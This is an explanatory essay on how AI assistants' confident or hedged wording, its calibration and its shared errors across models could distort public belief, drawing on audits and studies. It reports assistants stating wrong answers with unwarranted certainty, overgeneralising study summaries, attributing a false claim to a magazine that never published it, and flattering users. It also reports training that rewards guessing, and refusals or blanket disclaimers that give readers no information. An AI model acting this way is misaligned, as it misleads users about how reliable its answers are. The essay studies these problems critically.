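# How the Confidence AI Assistants Express Could Shift What the Public Believes

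## The claim and the terms it rests on

AI assistants are computer programs that answer questions in ordinary language. They include chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. The tone of an answer indicates how far to rely on its content. Suppose someone asks whether eating an egg every day is bad for the heart. An assistant might reply, "An egg a day does not raise the risk of heart disease in healthy adults," or "An egg a day probably does not raise the risk of heart disease in healthy adults, though the studies do not all agree." Both answers lean the same way, but the first gives the reader reason to consider the matter closed, while the second gives reason to watch for better evidence.

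Human advisers also misjudge how confident to sound, but in different ways. Some family doctors are too sure about eggs and others too cautious, so across a country their errors partly offset one another. A few assistants now advise as many people as a vast number of doctors, teachers and well-read friends once did. If the assistants' wording is consistently too sure or consistently too doubtful, whoever asks, the errors may stop offsetting one another, and the public could become more or less certain about disputed matters than the evidence justifies. The claim concerns tone more than falsehood, so it could hold even if every answer leaned the right way.

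### Confidence, hedging and calibration

A confidence expression is any wording, number or tone that conveys how certain an answer is, such as "certainly" or "70% likely". A plain declarative sentence also counts, because in English it sounds certain without any added word, and it is probably the most common kind. A hedge is a word or phrase that signals doubt, such as "might", "probably" or "I'm not sure".

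Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often statements made with that confidence are true. Weather forecasting gives the familiar case: a forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast gave a 70% chance of rain. In symbols, for every level of confidence c,

P(true | stated confidence = c) = c.

Under-hedging means sounding surer than the evidence warrants. For example, if an assistant attaches 90% confidence to a hundred answers and only seventy are true, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Over-hedging is the reverse, as when 90% of the answers labeled 60% confident are true.

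Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so one confident answer that turns out false does not prove under-hedging. Good calibration overall can also hide poor calibration on a particular kind of question. For example, an assistant could answer 1,000 questions, all in a tone that readers take to mean 90% sure, and get 855 of 900 settled questions right (95%) but only 45 of 100 disputed ones (45%). That makes 900 correct answers out of 1,000, exactly the 90% that the tone implied. The assistant is perfectly calibrated overall but badly under-hedged on the disputed questions, which are the ones that matter here.

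Verbal hedges are harder to score for calibration than numerical probabilities, because somebody must decide what probability a word like "probably" conveys, and readers differ about that. An assistant's wording can therefore match the evidence well for one reader and poorly for another.

### Three kinds of contested question

A contested question is one on which the public disagrees. People can disagree for different reasons, and how much an assistant should hedge depends on the reason.

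Sometimes the evidence is unsettled. Researchers have studied at length whether heavy social media use makes teenagers depressed, and they still disagree about the size of the effect and the direction of causation. A good answer hedges in proportion to that disagreement. An assistant can hedge too much or too little, and later research can in principle reveal which error it made.

In other cases, experts largely agree but many people think they don't. Climate scientists overwhelmingly hold that human activity has caused most of the warming since the middle of the twentieth century, while a large part of the public believes that scientists are split. An answer beginning "some scientists believe" would be over-hedged here and would reinforce that mistaken belief. Experts have been wrong before, which is a reason to match the wording to the strength of the evidence behind their agreement, but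 not to hedge merely because people argue.

On other questions, such as whether the law should permit assisted dying, two people can accept all the same facts and still disagree because their values differ. Calibration gives no practical guidance here because, even if moral claims are true or false, as some philosophers think, there is no agreed set of correct answers against which to score an assistant. A flat "yes" presents one ranking of values as a finding, and "probably yes" is hardly better because it suggests that more research would settle the question. An account of the considerations on each side, and of who gives them weight, is more useful to a reader. Much then depends on framing, which means presenting the same facts in a way that makes some considerations more prominent than others.

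Real questions often mix these kinds. The death penalty debate, for example, is partly about whether the penalty deters murder, which is a question about evidence, and the evidence is poor. It is also about whether the penalty is just, which is mainly a question about values. An assistant that says only "this is a debated topic" doesn't tell the reader which part of the debate further study could resolve.

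### What it means for collective belief to change

Collective belief is the distribution of a population's beliefs on a question. Its three properties are the average, the spread, and how firmly people hold their views. Each can change without the others changing.

Five people might put the chance that a claim is true at 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%. If each raises their estimate by ten points, the average rises from 50% to 60% and the spread does not change. If each instead moves halfway toward 50%, the estimates become 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60%, so the average stays at 50% and the spread halves.

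Firmness is harder to see because it does not show in the percentages. If two people both think that a treatment works for half of patients, one based on two patients and the other on a hundred, a survey would record identical opinions. But if both then hear of five more patients, all of whom recovered, and add them to the earlier cases, the first person's estimate rises to 6 out of 7, or 86%, and the second's to 55 out of 105, or 52%.

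"The public became too sure" can mean that average belief moved closer to certainty than the evidence supports, or that people now hold their opinions so firmly that new evidence hardly moves them, even if those opinions haven't changed. A confident answer from an assistant could have either effect or both. It could also narrow the spread of opinion at the same time, if people on both sides of a question move toward the answer.

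### An early version of the argument

The worry took roughly this form in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, and it drew on the psychology of learning. People form stronger and longer-lasting beliefs when they learn from someone who seems confident and knowledgeable. Even young children learn better from a speaker who claims to know a subject than from one who does not. In conversation, people also reveal their doubts when they say "I think", pause before answering, correct themselves or stumble. The models of that time produced fluent, confident text regardless of how good the underlying information was, so readers lacked the cues they normally use to discount what they hear. On this argument, the fact that humans also make errors does not excuse a model's errors, because human errors often come with signs of doubt.

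Timing makes the effect worse because people tend to consult an assistant when they are unsure, which is when they are most open to persuasion. Once they have an answer, their curiosity drops and they give later evidence less weight. A belief formed with high certainty is then hard to change, even after someone corrects the model that supplied it. Repetition strengthens belief further, even in statements that contradict what a person already knew. If many people get the same false belief from the same system, they can keep passing it to one another after the system has changed.

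This evidence was suggestive and indirect. The experiments concerned children, human speakers and repeated statements, and none of them measured how assistants' answers affect the people who read them. The argument also focused more on invented facts and social stereotypes than on hedging. Its lasting contribution was to treat tone as part of the harm and to trace that harm from one reader to a population.

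The description of the models is out of date. Assistants in 2026 write that evidence is mixed, decline to pick a side on some political questions, and will usually give a percentage if a user asks for one. Many search the web and link to pages that readers can open. They are also far more accurate than the models of 2023, so a confident tone is more often justified on factual questions, and they could now realistically hedge too much. It is still unclear whether they express doubt in the right places, which depends largely on how developers train them. The psychological half of the argument is less dated because it concerns readers.

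### How many people the assistants reach

The best public data on who uses AI assistants comes from the United States. For the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. They found that 49% use chatbots, about half of them daily, and that 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Another 10% were not sure whether they had, so some people may be reading an assistant's wording without noticing its source. In August 2024, the share who had ever used a chatbot was 33%, but Pew worded that question differently and asked only people who had heard of chatbots.

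Much of this use has nothing to do with contested questions. The most relevant uses here are searching for information (42% of all adults), getting medical advice (20%) and getting news (13%). Among chatbot users, 58% told Gottfried and colleagues that the tools make them better informed, and 10% said the tools make them less informed. Among non-users, 45% gave distrust of the information's accuracy as a major reason for not using chatbots. Among adults under 50, 57% use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over, so any direct effect on belief would start out larger among younger adults.

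OpenAI and Google dominate the user counts worldwide. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. In October, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The two figures can't meaningfully be added together, because one counts weekly users and the other monthly users, and many people use both products.

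Shares of use are a better measure of concentration. Rijo also reports estimates from the measurement firm Comscore, which counted the prompts that Americans sent to seven assistants. Between January and June 2026, ChatGPT's share fell from 70% to 50%, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Their combined share fell from 87% to 80%. Comscore did not disclose its panel sizes or margins of error, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, but there is little doubt that use is concentrated in a few assistants.

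### The conditions the claim needs

Reach alone does not establish an effect on public belief. A simple model shows what else the claim requires. Suppose that a reader who consults an assistant ends up with a weighted average of their earlier belief and the confidence the assistant stated:

new belief = (1 − w) × old belief + w × stated confidence.

The weight w runs from 0, for someone who ignores the answer or never asks, to 1, for someone who adopts it whole. Let d be the departure, meaning the stated confidence minus the confidence that the evidence warrants. Had the assistant's wording matched the evidence, the reader would have ended up w × d lower, so w × d is the distortion that the wording caused. Across a population of N people, the distortion of average belief is

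D = (1/N) × Σ wᵢdᵢ.

For D to be large, four things must hold:

1. Stated confidence departs from the evidence, so that d is not zero.
2. The departures are alike across assistants, so that d has the same sign for people who use different products.
3. Readers adopt the confidence they read, so that w is well above zero.
4. The individual shifts do not cancel when added up over the population.

To get a sense of scale, suppose, with invented values, that 42% of adults, the share who search for information with chatbots, ask about the same question. If each gives the answer a weight of 0.3 and every assistant overstates the case by 20 points, average belief moves by 0.42 × 0.3 × 20, or about 2.5 points. If half of those people instead use an assistant that understates the case by 10 points, the shift falls to about 0.6. In practice, far fewer than 42% of adults would ask a chatbot about any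 one question, which lowers the figure, but search summaries and conversations with friends raise it by spreading the wording to people who never asked.

The second condition matters more as use spreads across several assistants, as it did during 2026. As long as one product receives half of all prompts, its departures could move the average even if its rivals behaved differently.

A population can also become too sure without meeting the fourth condition, because that condition applies to the average and opposite shifts in belief can cancel out. For example, a sycophantic assistant, meaning one that tends to agree with or flatter the user, might tell people on each side of a dispute, with too much confidence, that they are right. Their beliefs would shift in opposite directions and D could be zero, but the spread of belief would widen, and people on both sides would probably hold their views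 more firmly.

No study appears to have measured this whole chain. Such a study would have to compare assistants' stated confidence with the evidence on a set of contested questions, randomly vary the assistants' tone for large numbers of ordinary users over months, and track the average, spread and firmness of those users' beliefs. Only the companies that run the assistants could easily vary the tone this way. Even they would struggle to find a comparison group, because users who receive different tones talk to each other and most adults already read AI summaries. Existing studies test the links separately, with different people, questions and models, so a strong result for one link cannot make up for a weak result for the next.

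## How assistants come to sound sure or unsure

An assistant can express the wrong level of confidence because the language model behind it assigns a claim a higher probability than the evidence warrants, or because the wording does not match the model's probability. These problems have different causes and remedies, so it helps to follow one answer from the model's probabilities to the finished sentence.

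### From probabilities to wording

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. If a user asked many times who directed an obscure film, the model might name Smith 60% of the time, Jones 30% and somebody else 10%. That spread is the model's internal uncertainty, which researchers often estimate by asking a question ten or twenty times and counting how many answers are consistent with the first.

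The user sees only one of the answers a model could have generated. If the model gives a 60% probability to "Smith" and 40% to other names, the user may read "Smith directed the film" with no sign that the model could have named someone else. A hedge such as "probably" would convey this uncertainty, but how likely the model is to generate one depends on how people write such sentences in the training text, what developers rewarded later, and the instructions in the prompt. Training can make hedges track the model's internal uncertainty, but it isn't guaranteed to.

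A language model's probabilities start out fairly well calibrated, meaning they roughly match how often the model is right. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict a huge body of text, and its loss is larger the less probability it gave to the text that came next. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why this favors calibration. If a model gave too much probability to all the statements it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the loss, so training should already have done so. Consistent with this account, the probabilities OpenAI's GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers in 2023 matched its accuracy well after pretraining, but less well after reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains a model to produce high-scoring answers.

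A model that is well calibrated on average can still make confident errors, because many sources can repeat the same mistake. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 99 trivia questions, then asked each question three more times. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors and repeated four of them on all three further runs. Claude Sonnet 5 made eight and repeated two. Hedges that perfectly matched the models' internal uncertainty would not have warned anyone about those six answers. Similarly, the spread of a model's answers to a contested question may partly reflect how often people have written in favor of each position, which is a poor guide to the evidence.

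### Measuring the gap between tone and accuracy

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort n answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in group m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average stated confidence.

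*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) assigns probability bands to common phrases that express confidence, based on research into how people interpret them: 40–55% for "possible", 55–70% for "likely", 80–90% for "very likely" and above 90% for "certain". The table below takes one value from each band and applies these values to 200 invented answers, counting a plain statement as "certain".

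| Wording | Assigned probability | Answers | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement or "certain" | 95% | 120 | 96 (80%) | 15 points too sure | 0.6 × 15 = 9 |
| "Very likely" | 85% | 40 | 32 (80%) | 5 points too sure | 0.2 × 5 = 1 |
| "Likely" | 65% | 20 | 15 (75%) | 10 points too unsure | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
| "Possible" | 50% | 20 | 14 (70%) | 20 points too unsure | 0.1 × 20 = 2 |

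The ECE is 13 points, or 0.13. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so it counts under-hedging and over-hedging the same way. But the sign matters for average public belief. Keeping it gives 9 + 1 − 1 − 2 = 7, so this assistant sounds 7 points too sure overall.

The result also depends on the numbers assigned to the phrases. If readers take a plain statement to mean 85% confidence rather than 95%, the ECE falls from 13 points to 7, even though the answers are the same. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) points out that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

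An assistant's stated confidence can also be unhelpful even when its ECE is low. The assistant in the table got 157 of 200 answers right, or 78.5%. If it attached "78.5% likely" to every answer, its ECE would be zero, but readers couldn't tell which answers to doubt. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 means that stated confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and a score of 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

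### How much information the hedges carry

Models' default wording has scored poorly on these measures. Tao and colleagues tested a range of 2025 models on factual questions, with and without an instruction to hedge when unsure. On SimpleQA, the hardest of their three question sets, GPT-5's default wording had an ECE of 0.47 and an AUROC of 0.50, so its hedges didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.54 and 0.62. The instruction to hedge cut Claude's ECE to 0.20 and raised its AUROC to 0.82, but hardly changed GPT-5's scores.

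Claude's improvement suggests that the model had usable information about its own reliability that its default style didn't convey. The same was probably true of GPT-5, since its AUROC was 0.72 when it gave its confidence as a number. The sizes of these gaps may not be typical of everyday use. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, answered only about 20% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, and a confident tone is poorly calibrated at that level of accuracy. On an easier set, where it got nearly 60% right, the ECE of its default wording was 0.25, compared with 0.48 on SimpleQA.

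Models may use hedges consistently but in their own way. A model might write "perhaps" whenever it is 80% sure, for example, and a regular user could learn to read it accordingly. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this idea on 13 models and 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They told each model to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain, estimated the internal confidence behind each sentence by repeated sampling, and averaged it for each hedge. They then checked whether a hedge's average predicted the model's confidence on new questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 for questions of the same type and by 0.12 to 0.29 for other types.

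Most models ranked the phrases in roughly the same order from one dataset to another. Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases, and much of the consistency came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. When they excluded unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but little from whether it says "likely" or "possible".

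Stated numbers did better in the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues. The two models were right on 91% and 92% of the questions, with ECEs of 0.03 and 0.05 and AUROCs above 0.93. These figures are rough because each model made only eight or nine errors. Rewording the request for a probability while keeping the answer fixed also moved the stated number by 4 to 8 points on average. Few people ask an assistant for a percentage, so most see only its wording, which is less informative.

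Developers can train models to word their answers in a way that better matches their internal confidence. Eikema and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of several thousand questions, added a phrase to each answer to reflect how much the answers agreed, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. They scored the match between wording and internal confidence on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relation. Three small open models started at 0.52 or 0.53, reached at most 0.59 when asked to express uncertainty, and reached 0.71 to 0.79 after the training. In the one model whose accuracy they report, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

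### Why training can remove hedges

Training can teach models to hedge well, but by default they don't. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, blame the tests that developers use to compare models. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of its best guess earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". Guessing never scores worse, so developers who train models for high scores encourage them to guess. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

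Their remedy is to charge for mistakes and to state the charge in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, and not answering scores 0, then a model with probability p of being right gains on average by answering when p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) is above zero. This simplifies to p > t. A mistake loses 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 points when t is 0.75, and 9 points when t is 0.9. When t is 0.75, a model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% sure loses 0.6.

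This scheme rewards a model for knowing when not to answer, which is only part of hedging well. At t = 0.75, correct answers held with 76% and 99% confidence earn the same point, so the model gains nothing by saying "probably" for one and not the other. Rewarding degrees of confidence requires a rule such as the Brier score, which penalizes a model that states confidence q by (1 − q)² when the claim is true and q² when it is false. If the claim has probability p of being true, the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). This is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its actual chance of being right.

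Both schemes need an answer key, which many contested questions lack. An assistant's tone on those questions must therefore come largely from habits learned elsewhere, written policies and human ratings. The argument about tests is also based on incentives. Kalai and colleagues did not train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare how they hedged.

Researchers suspected early on that human ratings affect how sure assistants sound. After pretraining, developers commonly ask people to choose between pairs of answers, train a "reward model" to predict their choices, and then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined this process in models from 2023. One publicly available reward model gave an average score of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to statements with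 added certainty ("I'm sure it's…") and −1.86 to statements with added doubt. In the human ratings used to train it, expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Added certainty was also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters preferred plain answers, which readers tend to hear as confident even without added emphasis.

The difference in the human ratings is small, and it might partly reflect quality, since answers that express doubt may also be worse answers. The test of the reward model used questions about capital cities, where doubt is usually out of place. The finding is best treated as evidence about past ratings. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether raters still penalize doubt, because the leading companies do not publish their current rating data. Later work has not overturned the finding, but it has focused on the wording models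 produce rather than on the raters, and has found that some models hedge much better after a simple instruction or some extra training.

### Pressure toward caution and neutrality

Companies also have reasons to make assistants sound less sure. An answer that favors a party in an election, or tells a patient to stop taking a drug, can cause harm and bring complaints or lawsuits. As a result, assistants have refused to answer, added disclaimers, and presented several views without choosing among them.

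Refusal was once common. Simon, Fletcher and Nielsen (2024), in *How Generative AI Chatbots Responded to Questions and Fact-checks*, collected 300 responses to 100 questions about the 2024 British general election. Gemini often declined to answer, while ChatGPT and the search assistant Perplexity usually answered directly. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, leading chatbots declined 31% of questions about false claims in the news in August 2024 and none a year later, in tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. Over the same period, the share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

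Fewer refusals cannot explain the whole rise. In 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of the questions and repeated a falsehood in 18% of all cases, so about 26% of their answers were false. At that rate, answering every question would have raised the total from 18% to 26%, but it rose to 35%. The questions they had previously declined may have been harder. Web search may also have contributed. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports NewsGuard's finding that the assistants had begun to search for current news and sometimes drew on unreliable sites.

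Unlike a hedge, a "consult a doctor" disclaimer added to every health answer gives readers no information about how well supported a particular claim is. An assistant can include the disclaimer and still state the claim with too much certainty. McNeil (2026), in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, argues that this certainty is a problem for everyday questions, such as whether magnesium helps people sleep, which have been studied far less than vaccines. He writes that AI "almost never" says that nobody knows. McNeil has an interest in the matter, having founded Metafact because web searches left people to weigh health evidence alone, but the distinction between well-studied and little-studied questions is useful.

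The companies' published policies ask assistants both to be open about doubt and to hold back from persuading users. OpenAI's Model Spec, its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026), has changed several times. The first version, as summarized in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, included the defaults "Express uncertainty" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In the February 2025 version, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, "Express uncertainty" was a guideline, the lowest rank of instruction, which the context of a conversation can override. That version also directed the assistant to assume an objective point of view and avoid giving regulated advice, such as medical or legal advice. A more recent version directs it to emphasize "positions with the strongest scientific support", which should discourage false balance where experts agree.

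Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, asks for calibrated uncertainty even where that conflicts with the position of an official body. The version Anthropic published in January 2026 also says that because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

These documents describe how the companies want their assistants to behave, but the assistants may not behave that way. OpenAI released GPT-5 after adopting "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, yet in the test by Tao and colleagues, the model's default hedges had no relation to its accuracy. Neutrality can also lead assistants to hedge too much on matters where experts largely agree. It is unclear how often this happens, because auditors mostly look for false statements and missing caveats, and few count unwarranted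 caveats.

### What audits of public assistants have found

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026) comes closer than most audits to testing confidence. The British fact-checking charity asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff marked the repeated responses to 22 of the questions by hand against prepared answers. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The criteria included whether a response communicated uncertainty and stayed consistent over time.

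Many responses were accurate, and no model repeated the main piece of misinformation associated with the sensitive topics. The failures often involved leaving out where or when a statement applied. On questions where the law differs between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several models stated one part's rule as if it applied everywhere, and a reader who lives elsewhere has no cue that anything is missing. Some models also presented outdated policies or figures as current. To fix such an answer, the assistant needs to say where and when the rule applies, which adding "probably" would not do. With 22 questions, the audit is better evidence that these failures occur than of how common they are.

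Summaries of research can leave out the limits of a finding in much the same way. A trial may find that a drug reduced pain in 200 older women over eight weeks, and a summary may say only that the drug "reduces pain". Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B gave broader conclusions than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Most models overgeneralized even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. All ten models have since been superseded, so these rates may not describe the assistants of late 2026. The result still shows that a summary can overstate a study without containing any invented facts.

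Recent results on planted falsehoods are more encouraging. The American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which used 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026 they put all 30 questions to the six most widely used chatbots in the United States and collected results from search engines.

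An answer counted as a debunking only if it was accurate from the start, analyzed the claim or its sources correctly, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots met this standard about three-quarters of the time, and they left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. Overall, they debunked most of the stories but left falsehoods unchallenged more often than ordinary search results did. Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time, while Microsoft Bing's usually failed to. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links.

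The best answers in the NPR test gave specific reasons for doubt. Asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the reported figures appeared to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. The word "reportedly" would not have told readers why the number was doubtful. Meta AI did worse on a different story. It repeated a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, attributed it to a magazine that had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. That answer would do better if judged by the number of hedges, but people who read only the opening would have missed the warning. NPR found that search summaries seldom included even a late caveat like this.

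This test concerned false stories for which a correct answer existed, so it is weak evidence of how assistants word answers when the evidence is unsettled. Recent falsehoods are also unusually hard for assistants to handle, because reliable pages about them may not exist yet. But more reporting does not always solve the problem. In a separate analysis in August, Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about fake images and false claims both before and after its fact-checkers had written about them.

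### Rising accuracy and a confident tone

Assistants have become more accurate since 2023, which changes their calibration even if their wording stays the same. If plain statements suggest 95% confidence and 70% of them are true, they overstate accuracy by 25 points. If 90% are true, they overstate it by only 5. Hedged answers can become less well calibrated as accuracy rises. If "likely" suggests about 65% confidence, it suits answers that are right 65% of the time but understates accuracy by 25 points once 90% are right. Developers therefore have to keep adjusting the wording as their models improve, and findings about tone from 2023 or even 2025 may no longer hold.

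The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, found that models recalled facts better than a year before but still gave confident wrong answers at significant rates, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. The article also describes a test in which the Open Data Institute, a British research organization, found models generally accurate on questions about government services but sometimes badly wrong. Accuracy fell when the researchers forced the models to be more concise, so a short, direct answer can sound more authoritative but be less reliable.

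An audit of six commercial chatbots in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* found that they performed worse on news in Hindi and relied heavily on English-language sources. If an assistant sounds as sure in Hindi as it does in English, it is more overconfident in Hindi.

Better recall of facts cannot settle a question that researchers have not settled, such as whether magnesium helps people sleep. A more capable model can describe the existing trials more accurately, but its answer will match the evidence only if it also makes clear how little those trials establish.

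## How similar the assistants are to one another

A person who doubts ChatGPT's answer about eggs can put the same question to Gemini. If Gemini agrees, that should reassure them less if the two assistants tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent, two matching answers are right with probability 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%. If one assistant duplicates the other, the probability stays at 70%. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, uses this case to prove that a reader cannot tell from the answers alone whether the assistants are independent or duplicates. Telling the difference requires a record of how the assistants err over many questions.

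### Shared errors in forecasting

Forecasts make a good test because their outcomes eventually become known and because a probability is itself an expression of confidence. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model estimated the probability that the answer was "yes". The model's error was that probability minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so a 70% forecast for something that didn't happen was an error of +0.7.

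The three models' errors had pairwise correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together exactly. The models' training data might have included some of the outcomes, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions on which all three gave nearly certain, correct answers. The average was almost unchanged, at 0.78.

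All three models also leaned toward "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average. That lean matters more for public belief than the correlation does, because the average departure was in the same direction whichever of the three a person used.

For comparison, Spiro cites earlier research that found a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Comparing that range with 0.77 probably exaggerates the difference. When an outcome surprises everyone, every forecaster makes a large error in the same direction, so this measure produces some correlation by itself. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no mistaken beliefs. A fair comparison would need individual human forecasts on the same 568 questions.

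The models were also old. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and both had successors well before the paper appeared. Somewhat newer models still show considerable similarity. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket to four Claude models and two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. On the more recent events, squared errors correlated at 0.75 on average among the Claude models and at 0.53 between Claude and Qwen. Squaring removes the direction of an error, so these figures can't be compared directly with Spiro's.

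In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) used 113 questions to look for the best mix of five forecasts from a pool of models. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, while xAI's Grok 4 differed more. On a scale where answering 50% to everything scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, leaving Grok 4 out of the best mix lowered the score by about 1.7 points. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because the remaining models could largely replace it. On this evidence, someone who moves from ChatGPT to Gemini, the two most used assistants, gets less of a second opinion than someone who moves to Grok.

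### How many opinions several assistants are worth

A standard formula from survey statistics converts a correlation into an effective number of independent sources. Suppose n sources have errors of equal variance, and every pair correlates at r. The average of their errors then has a variance (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single source. Averaging k independent sources would give 1/k. Setting the two equal gives

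effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

A person who consults three assistants at r = 0.77 gets the equivalent of 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 3 / 2.54, or about 1.2, independent opinions. Spiro gives the figure as 1.3, which is the limit the formula approaches as the number of assistants grows.

The result depends heavily on r, which varies with the task. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 independent ones. Across three sets of such items, the models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, and human annotators 4.0 to 5.8. The comparison somewhat favors people, since Kohli counted the answer chosen by most of 100 annotators as correct.

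| Correlation between errors | 3 sources | 10 sources | Unlimited sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (middle of the range cited for people) | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.39 (nine models judging sentences) | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.77 (three models forecasting) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Unanimity among assistants is weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

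The formula also leaves out any lean the sources share, because a correlation measures only how errors vary around their average. Averaging Spiro's three models would still leave a lean of about 11 points toward "yes", and adding more models with the same lean would not reduce it.

The limit in the last column of the table is an information ceiling, and Bara shows where it comes from when many copies of a model read the same source. The source differs from the truth by an error with variance σ². Each copy misreads the source by a further error with variance ν², and the misreadings of any two copies correlate at γ. The average of m readings then has an error variance of

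σ² + γν² + (1 − γ)ν²/m.

Only the last term shrinks as m grows. Extra copies can average out the errors unique to each reading, but not the source's own error or the misreading that all the copies share.

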